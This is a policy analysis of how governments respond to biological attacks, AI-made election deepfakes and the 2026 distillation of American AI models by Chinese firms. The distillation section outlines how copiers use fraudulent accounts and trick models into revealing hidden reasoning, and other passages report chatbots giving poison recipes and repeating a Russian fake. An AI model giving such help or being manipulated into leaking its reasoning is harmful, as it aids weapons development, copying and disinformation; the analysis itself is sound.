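Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone, but a biological weapon could kill millions. If governments respond to attacks according to how dangerous they are, we would expect them to treat any biological attack as a national-security matter, even when the attacker has no ties to a foreign state. Few cases are available to test this. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks.

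### Oregon and Tokyo

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh living on a commune in rural Oregon put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in a nearby town. They hoped that sick voters would stay at home and the commune's candidates would win a county election. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

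Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused the commune in a House speech in February 1985 but persuaded few people. That autumn Rajneesh accused his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and investigators found the bacteria in the commune's laboratory. Sheela pleaded guilty to assault and attempted murder. The federal government started no new programme, even after it knew that the outbreak had been an attack.

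*Aum Shinrikyo* describes how members of the apocalyptic Japanese religious group of that name tried to release a toxin from a vehicle near Japan's parliament in April 1990 and travelled to Zaire in 1993 to look for the Ebola virus. In the summer of 1993, the group sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. The strain was harmless, and neighbours noticed only a terrible smell. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that local environmental health officials received 118 complaints in one day. The group had already refused their request to inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious health risk outside.

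On March 20, 1995, members of the same group released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on Tokyo subway trains. They killed 13 people and injured thousands. Police raided the group's compounds two days later, and a court soon revoked the group's legal status as a religious organization.

| Attack | Who did it | Deaths | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad bars, 1984 | An American commune | 0 | Local health inquiry | Criminal convictions |
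| Anthrax in Tokyo, 1993 | A Japanese religious group | 0 | Inspection of a bad smell | None until the sarin attack |
| Sarin in Tokyo, 1995 | The same group | 13 | Mass police raids | Surveillance law in Japan, emergency training in American cities |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An American government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | Health inquiry, then the FBI | New laws and tens of billions of dollars for biodefense |

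The two Tokyo attacks make a good comparison because they had the same culprit. The chemical attack caused a national crisis because people died and everyone could see it was an attack, whereas the biological one led to a visit from health inspectors. The sarin attack also led the United States to prepare for biological weapons as well as chemical ones. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks* reports that about 120 of the largest American cities have received federal money since the mid-1990s to train and equip for both.

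### Who sent the anthrax letters?

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Health officials began the investigation, but the FBI soon took over once a deliberate act was suspected, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

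The anthrax letters praised Allah and were dated September 11, 2001. In mid-October President Bush said there might be a link to Osama bin Laden, and Senator John McCain said on television that some of the anthrax might have come from Iraq. Neither idea was absurd. *Anthrax revisited* reports that al-Qaeda had allegedly been trying, without success, to make an anthrax weapon since the mid-1990s.

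But the foreign explanation quickly lost support. On November 9 the FBI published a profile of a lone man with some scientific skill, probably an American, and in December the White House said that the evidence increasingly pointed to a domestic source. Congress and the president started most of their response programmes after investigators already suspected an American.

### The mobilization

Before the attacks, the federal government spent roughly half a billion dollars a year on civilian biodefense. *Giants on Clay Feet* values the bioterrorism bill that Bush signed on January 10, 2002, at $2.9 billion and notes that spending on preparedness had already been rising. *Biosurveillance* cites a government report that puts the total from 2001 to 2007 at almost $32 billion.

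Congress also tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens. A law passed in October 2001 barred most citizens of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism from handling such pathogens. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and their staff to pass FBI checks. The act passed almost unanimously, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*.

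In December 2002 the administration announced a plan to vaccinate some 10 million health, emergency and military workers against smallpox. Officials feared that Iraq had kept a secret stock of the virus, although the letters had contained no smallpox and nobody in the world had caught the disease since 1978. The army that invaded Iraq found no smallpox there. Only about 40,000 civilians took part in the plan. Many health workers thought the vaccine's side effects were a greater risk than an attack.

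Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market. The law also let officials authorize unapproved medicines in an emergency. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* credits the project with 11 new products in the national stockpile but notes that people still argue about how successful it was.

Officials continued to connect the letters with Iraq after investigators had turned to Americans. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations Security Council that a teaspoon of anthrax in an envelope had shut down the Senate. He argued that a hostile state might have the same weapon, without saying that Iraq had sent the envelope. A domestic attack can therefore make people more afraid of a rival by showing them what the rival could do.

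### The FBI's conclusion

The FBI spent years investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill before turning to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The FBI eventually cleared Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and announced that Ivins had acted alone.

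The *Amerithrax Investigative Summary*, which Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes, states that by 2007 investigators had "conclusively determined" that the spores came from a batch Ivins had made and kept. In 2011, however, a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary (2011). This does not clear Ivins, because the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as unexplained nights in the laboratory. But no court tested the case, so his guilt is an official conclusion rather than a proven fact.

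Biodefense programmes did not shrink after 2008, which suggests that people did not support them only because they blamed a foreign enemy. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) found that Bush, Obama and both parties in Congress supported the programmes over 16 years.

The main change was in the rules for insiders. Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009, and a 2010 order by Obama led to continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Ivins's old institute suspended most of its research to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials not listed in its records.

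*Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* quotes a 2006 law that covers emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural". The discovery of a domestic culprit can't explain this broader scope, because Congress passed the law two years before the FBI publicly identified Ivins, when Hurricane Katrina and bird flu were on people's minds.

The danger can explain why the programmes survived, because anthrax is equally deadly whoever posts it. But by 2008 companies also had contracts, universities had new laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security had worked on biodefense from the start, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. All three would probably have defended their budgets even if the danger had faded.

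### Did the research add to the risk?

Critics such as Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the new spending made an attack or an accident more likely because it gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens. The anthrax letters lend some support to this argument. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies them as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, and attributes the anthrax to the culprit's own laboratory. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an army laboratory in Utah had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade.

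The research has also been useful. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the United States had a suitable vaccine partly because it had paid for one as a defence against smallpox. This is a good argument for developing vaccines but a weaker one for having so many laboratories, since each extra laboratory is another place where something can go wrong and may not help develop a vaccine.

### Epidemics without an attacker

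The salad-bar case shows that governments do not always treat biological harm as a security matter. Natural epidemics are also evidence of this, though less clear.

Influenza kills thousands of Americans every year, and tens of thousands in bad years, yet health agencies treat it as routine. AIDS had killed more than 400,000 Americans by the time the Clinton administration called it a threat to national security in 2000, and officials then worried mostly about the stability of other countries. Two people died of Ebola in the United States in 2014, but President Obama sent about 3,000 troops to West Africa to help contain it, and the Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace.

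A new disease that spreads fast and kills horribly seems to alarm governments more than a familiar one that kills more people, so the number of deaths doesn't seem to decide whether they treat a disease as a national-security threat. Governments can also blame a rival for an epidemic that nobody started on purpose. President Trump called Covid-19 "the Chinese virus" within months of its appearance, before anyone had established how it began.

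### AI-assisted cases

No publicly known biological attack that harmed anyone has involved AI. The nearest case is a plot in India, where police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025. Prosecutors accuse them of planning a mass poisoning with the toxin ricin, under the direction of foreign handlers linked to Islamic State. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that the doctor had not managed to isolate the toxin when police arrested him.

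India treated the case as a national-security matter, and its national counter-terrorism agency took over in January 2026, according to South First's *NIA files charges against three including Hyderabad doctor over bioterrorism conspiracy*. AI seems to have had little to do with that response, since a terrorist plot involving a poison would have alarmed Indian officials with or without AI. The state broadcaster's account of the charges, News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), describes the foreign handlers, the weapons and the toxin but does not mention a chatbot.

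Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five less clear-cut cases. In the most worrying one, a platform gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One of them asked for help with a grant application for research, to be carried out at a military institute, that would make a virus more harmful. Anthropic blocked the request, banned the accounts and informed government authorities and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days.

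Research like this can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim to know which the scientists wanted. It withheld their names and countries because they might be innocent, but it also wrote of "adversarial state institutions", which invites readers to guess which states it meant.

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's biological defence programmes under Obama, described the cases outright as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber wanted to keep such models from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea. Representative Greg Casar read the same report as evidence against leaving safety to the industry, complaining that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. The facts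 were ambiguous enough for both men to find support for what they already wanted, as the teller explanation would predict.

Reporters also made the findings sound worse. Anthropic had found about 35 research projects in a 30-day search and described most of them as ordinary civilian science, but McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, presented all of them as potentially concerning.

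### Precautions without an attack

AI companies began to take stronger precautions in 2025. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI concluded in April that its models were approaching its "high risk" level for biology. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added safeguards against helping with biological and other mass-casualty weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model would be useful for them.

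These precautions are voluntary. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that some users received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and no law required it to.

Experts disagree about how much such answers help. The New York Times describes a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. It also describes research in which chatbots taught novices some skills but helped little with the complex job of building a virus. Several of the scientists it interviewed were more worried about people who already have the training.

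The American government has reacted far less to these warnings than it did to the anthrax letters. Its AI plan of July 2025 called for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and for tests of what models can do in biology. But The New York Times reports that several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 without being replaced, and that budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half. (A White House official replied that staff in several agencies still worked on the problem.)

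Britain has made the biological risk from AI more explicitly a security matter. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put chemical and biological weapons among its priorities. Despite the new name, this is mostly riskification. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory but belongs to the science ministry, and it tests models instead of licensing them.

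The contrast with Washington's export controls and executive order of June 2026 is harder to explain. Both were responses to hacking ability, and the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but could not hack. Danger alone would not explain that difference, since the worst biological attack would kill far more people than the worst cyberattack.

One reason may be that hacking ability is much easier to demonstrate. An official can watch a model break into a test network, but nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a chatbot could make a working weapon. Biology also has no equivalent of the NSA, because the government's expertise is spread across health agencies, the army and Homeland Security. Neither problem mattered in 2001, because the letters had killed five people and officials needed no test to know that the weapon worked.

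## Foreign and domestic deepfakes

Synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered by AI) works the same way whether its author is foreign or domestic, so it is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether a foreign author changes the official response. In 2024, American officials dealt with fakes from both kinds of author. A domestic consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice before a primary in January, and Russian operators made fake videos before the presidential election in November.

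### A robocall and a ballot video

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters got a call in which Biden seemed to tell them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, found in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, wrote the script and an acquaintance cloned Biden's voice for $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls that displayed the number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden.

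The state attorney general's office and the FCC began investigating before anyone knew that the culprit was American. They traced the calls through phone company records, and the acquaintance publicly named Kramer a month after the calls. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had checked. The fine was for displaying a false number rather than for faking a voice, though the commission cited the misuse of AI as a reason for a higher penalty. It had to show only that Kramer meant to deceive or cause harm, not that the calls had kept anyone from voting.

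New Hampshire also charged Kramer with impersonating a candidate and with voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, according to Fortune (2024). He argued that the primary was a straw poll because the national party had not recognized it. Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports that the jury acquitted him of all charges. He had said all along that he wanted to provoke regulation of AI, which, if true, makes the calls a deliberate focusing event. Within three weeks of the calls, the FCC confirmed that its robocall rules cover AI voices.

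The easiest Russian case to compare began on October 24, 2024, when a video appeared that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Donald Trump. The Associated Press found that county officials were countering it within three hours. The next day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that Russian actors had manufactured the video (ODNI, 2024). A week later, ODNI published a similar statement about a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia (ODNI, 2024).

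On December 31 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization, and its director. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* says that Russian military intelligence paid for the center's AI server and a network of at least 100 fake news websites. It also accuses the center of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. It does not mention the ballot video, although researchers have attributed both that video and a fake one about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516.

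| | New Hampshire robocall | Pennsylvania ballot video |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Cloned voice | None mentioned by officials |
| Reach | 9,581 calls | Millions of views |
| Harm shown | Nuisance calls to a local Democrat, no measured effect on turnout | Accusations of fraud online, no measured effect on votes |
| Who responded | State attorney general and FCC | County election board, then intelligence and security agencies |
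| Legal power | Caller-ID law and state election crimes | None needed for the statement, emergency sanctions on a group linked to a similar video |
| Speed | Fine after eight months, acquittal after 17 | Public attribution after one day, sanctions after ten weeks |

The Russian video drew a faster response, and one much more focused on security, though nobody showed that either fake had changed a vote. The perpetrator explanation predicts this. But the cases also differed in other ways. The video reached far more people, appeared days before a presidential election for which the agencies had prepared, and was apparently a staged scene with an actor. AI can't explain the difference in treatment, since the case that clearly involved AI was left to a telephone regulator.

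### Why the law treats the authors differently

American law protects many lies about politics. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, so a state that wants to punish a domestic deepfake usually has to find some other wrong, such as fraud or the false caller ID number that Kramer used.

California took a more direct approach in 2024 with two laws. One banned the knowing distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued over both. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down the first law because it restricted protected speech and the second because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users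 post. More than half of the states have laws on political deepfakes. Many of these laws only require a label, and courts have tested few of them.

Foreigners abroad have no such protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaign spending by most foreign nationals, and in 2020 it said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. The sanctions on the Moscow center rest on an emergency that President Trump declared in 2018 over foreign interference in elections. They freeze any assets the center has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it, and the government imposed them without a trial.

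The government can also use the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government or organization to disclose it. In 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over a $10 million operation to covertly spread pro-Russian stories, according to The Record. The offence was hiding who was paying, similar to Kramer's use of a false number, and in both cases the law punished concealment because it could not easily punish the message.

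This division works badly once Americans start sharing a foreign fake. An American who reposts a Russian video is a domestic speaker, and the Supreme Court recognized Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda in a 1965 case about communist mail. The government can therefore punish the author of a foreign fake but can do little to stop it from spreading. China doesn't need the distinction because its government also polices AI-made rumours spread by its own citizens.

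### Slovakia and Romania

Two European elections often appear in lists of votes that AI disrupted, and both are weaker examples than they seem.

Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both denied the conversation took place, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Šimečka's party lost to the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine. But no one has shown that the clip decided the result or publicly established who made it. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that the attention to the clip obscured other reasons for the outcome, such as politicians' own falsehoods and low trust in institutions.

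The Slovak foreign ministry summoned a Russian diplomat that weekend to protest an ordinary press statement, in which the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service openly accused Washington of meddling on Šimečka's behalf. The statement caused more diplomatic trouble than the deepfake, whose author was unknown.

In Romania the response was much stronger, though AI played a smaller part. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign of about 25,000 TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to promote him, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6. Its ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of AI, but the published evidence mostly concerned the accounts and payments,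 and no deepfake was central to it.

The documents suggested a state actor and compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but did not prove that Russia had run this one. Romanian tax investigators later found that a mainstream party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The court took the extreme step of annulling a national election on incomplete evidence of foreign involvement, after a candidate had already benefited. The size of the apparent harm therefore probably mattered as much as who was suspected of causing it.

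### Washington closes its units

By the end of 2024, the American government had a fairly settled procedure for foreign fakes. Within months the Trump administration had dismantled much of it:

- In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her memo also limited criminal charges under the foreign-agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage.
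- The same month, the Department of Homeland Security put CISA staff who worked on election disinformation on leave, and it stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared warnings.
- In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation.
- In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would wind down her office's Foreign Malign Influence Center.

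Officials justified these cuts mainly as a defence of free speech. Rubio said his department's office had been used to censor Americans, and Bondi wrote of ending "weaponization". The complaint had a real basis, since an agency that reports foreign posts to a platform will sometimes report an American's, and a company may find it hard to refuse a request from the FBI. But that is not a reason for the government to stop telling the public who made a fake, because a public statement like the one about the ballot video does not remove anyone's post.

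In the terms of securitization theory, the officials had changed both what they were protecting and what threatened it. They had earlier treated Russia as a threat to elections, and now they treated the agencies themselves as a threat to Americans' freedom to speak.

### The 2026 midterms

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexually abusing a former student. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one of two versions had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. Researchers quickly attributed the videos to Storm-1516, which often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes similar videos that misused real people's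 names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

AI also helped spread the story. The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. No authoritative rebuttal existed yet. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

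The intelligence agencies were still monitoring foreign influence efforts. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a classified assessment shared with Congress covered efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to influence voters, and found that no country was trying to hack voting systems. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that lawmakers had better access to intelligence under the new director, Jay Clayton. But the public learned of the assessment from two Democrats on the intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes.

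Private researchers named the culprit within 24 hours, but the government still had not done so a week later, according to analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. 洪 (2026) summarizes their work for Taiwanese readers in *干擾美國期中選舉 俄羅斯特工植入深偽影像*. Shalev (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, could find no statement from the intelligence director, the FBI or CISA blaming Russia by the night before the election (*Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*).

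This is a better controlled comparison than the robocall and the ballot video. In October 2024 Storm-1516 had spread a very similar false accusation against Walz, and intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia within about a week. Two years later the source, the method and the victim's party were the same and the harm was equally obvious, but the administration had changed. That is strong evidence for the teller explanation, and it counts against the idea that a hostile state's involvement is enough to bring a public accusation, let alone a security response.

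Two differences between the cases weaken the comparison a little. Walz was running for vice president, and a false claim about Talarico, a Senate candidate, may have seemed less urgent. Party interest could also have influenced both administrations, since both men were Democrats. Officials exposed the attack on Walz under a Democratic administration and were silent about the one on Talarico under a Republican administration.

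Federal channels for warning local officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CISA published its election security plan only 40 days before the vote, which officials considered too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). Johnson's *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (2026) reports that some states had begun to build their own defence networks.

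Senior Democrats worried about the opposite danger, that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit results he disliked. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reports that they wanted to be able to reach intelligence officials immediately if he did. An administration can exaggerate foreign interference as well as keep quiet about real foreign fakes, and outsiders without access to the intelligence would struggle to correct it in either case.

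### Do foreign fakes deserve harsher treatment?

Limited evidence suggests that foreign fakes don't persuade more people than domestic ones. If they did, that would be a good reason to treat them more harshly. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared what almost 1,500 American Twitter users saw during the 2016 campaign with their survey responses. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and everyone saw far more posts from American politicians and news media. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. It covered only one platform, before modern deepfakes, so it can't rule out an effect in a close race.

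AI may not have made political fakes much more convincing. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger) found that a fabricated scandal deceived people about as often in a deepfake video as in text or audio. View counts also exaggerate the reach of some Russian campaigns. In 2026 one network spread deepfakes of celebrities such as Robert De Niro telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Bloomberg found that fake engagement pushed some clips to 200,000 views in an hour, after which the count stopped rising, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks these operations, told NPR that it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, but that a fake can reinforce what people already believe. A domestic fake can do that just as well, and its creator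 probably knows the audience better.

The better arguments for treating foreign deepfakes more harshly hold regardless of how persuasive the deepfakes are. Unlike citizens, a foreign intelligence service has no right to take part in the country's elections. Domestic creators are also within reach of the courts. A Russian officer will almost certainly never have to answer to a jury, as Kramer did, so sanctions and public accusation may be the only penalties available.

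Identifying a foreign source may also protect voters. In *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (2021), Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck showed Americans political memes made by Russian operators. Labels identifying the source made some participants less inclined to believe or share the memes, though the effect varied with the participant's party and the meme.

All this supports different penalties for foreign and domestic deepfakes, but voters need the same protection from both. Someone who stays at home because of a fake call loses the same vote whether the caller was in New Orleans or Moscow. Voters need a correction within hours, before chatbots start repeating the claim, and usually before anyone can know who made the fake. Bucks County's election officials were already responding to the ballot video a day before anyone in Washington blamed Russia.

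## Theft of AI secrets and copying by distillation

The harm from a stolen AI secret depends on who gets it, whereas a deepfake does voters the same harm whoever made it. The developer still has the secret after the theft and mainly loses its lead over whoever took it. The largest such dispute in 2026 was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of copying their models this way, and by September three American security agencies had taken up the accusation.

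### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to turn large models into small ones. A large model that recognizes photographs gives a probability to every label, perhaps 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and almost nothing for "lorry". A small model trained to reproduce these probabilities also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries, which the label "dog" alone would not teach it.

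Commercial chatbots mostly hide such probabilities, so outsiders have to work with text. A company that wants its own model to write better programs might proceed like this:

1. It sends thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model.
2. It collects the answers and discards the programs that don't work.
3. It trains its own model to give the remaining answers when it gets the same tasks.
4. It tests the result and writes new tasks for whatever the model still does badly.

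CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses of the stronger model. A copier can trick the model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide, or use the model to remove errors from training data. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts at hard problems, so that the weaker one learns which strategies succeed.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. In April, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explained to senators how distillation differs from theft. The table is based on her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

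| What someone takes | How they get it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers (distillation) | By asking questions, often through false accounts | A model of their own, and the skill and computing power to train it |
| Model weights | By copying a file of several terabytes from the developer | Computers to run the model |
| Research secrets, sometimes a single sentence long | From internal messages, or by hiring someone who knows them | Data and computing power |
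| Chip designs | From internal documents | A factory that can make the chips, which few companies have |

The theft of a model's weights would be the greatest loss, because the thief would have the complete model and could alter it at will. None of the thefts Toner listed involved weights. In one, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology.

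### What the law says

The clearest legal wrong in the Chinese cases is breach of contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the copying broke their terms of service because it was done to train competing models. But a contract is hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou that bought its access from a reseller.

Copyright probably helps even less. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in what its model writes. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the answers to their customers.

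Trade-secret law is less clear. It lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it forbids getting the secret through misrepresentation, so copying a model through false accounts could break the law. A developer would first have to show that answers it sells to the public contain a secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes that question as novel. It suggests that a charge of unauthorized computer access might fit better, although prosecutors could seldom enforce an indictment against someone in China.

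### From complaint to security advisory

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after the company released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent the House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, blamed the Chinese Communist Party, whose playbook he summarized as "steal, copy, and kill", NDTV reports. Within a day, OpenAI's complaint about a competitor had become an accusation against a rival state's ruling party.

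Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some exchanges were requests for harmless replies to questions about Chinese dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's model to avoid those subjects. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

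Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and gave some reasons, such as account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its original report on GTG-1002, the spying campaign it blamed on the Chinese state, had included neither. This time it accused companies, which are easier to identify from their accounts than a government behind a group of hackers.

The White House took up the accusation on April 23 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would publicly list the companies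 responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department then repeated the accusation abroad in a cable that named the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

In September the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes the copying as "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is much weaker than saying the government ordered it, since governments know about many things their companies do.

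Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the original R1 is older than every Claude model on the list. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

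They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was publicly available for only about eighteen days before Moonshot released K3, so Fable's answers probably influenced only the last stage of training.

This met three of the four markers of security treatment. Security agencies led the response, described the copying as a threat and pointed to a rival state. They did not use exceptional powers, the fourth marker, but advised companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers.

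### Lost safeguards and military use

The main security argument is that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions learns to program, but it doesn't learn which requests Claude would have refused. Some safeguards are separate filters on the developer's servers, so the copier never gets them. Anthropic warned that copies could therefore help people develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that anyone could use the copies if the copier published their weights.

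The argument is plausible, but Anthropic published no tests to support it. American evaluators found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones, but this doesn't show that copying was the cause. A Chinese company that trained a model entirely on its own data could also neglect safeguards, and a copier could add good ones.

The other worry is that the copied abilities will reach China's armed forces. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Just Security cites research that found dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

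These contracts show that the Chinese military uses Chinese AI, but it presumably would do so even without distillation. The importance of the copying depends on how much it improved the models. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had also built a tool on Meta's Llama, which they had no need to copy secretly because Meta gave it away.

### How much did the copying help?

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner thought it was probably not even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, concedes that nobody can measure its effect directly. To do so, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

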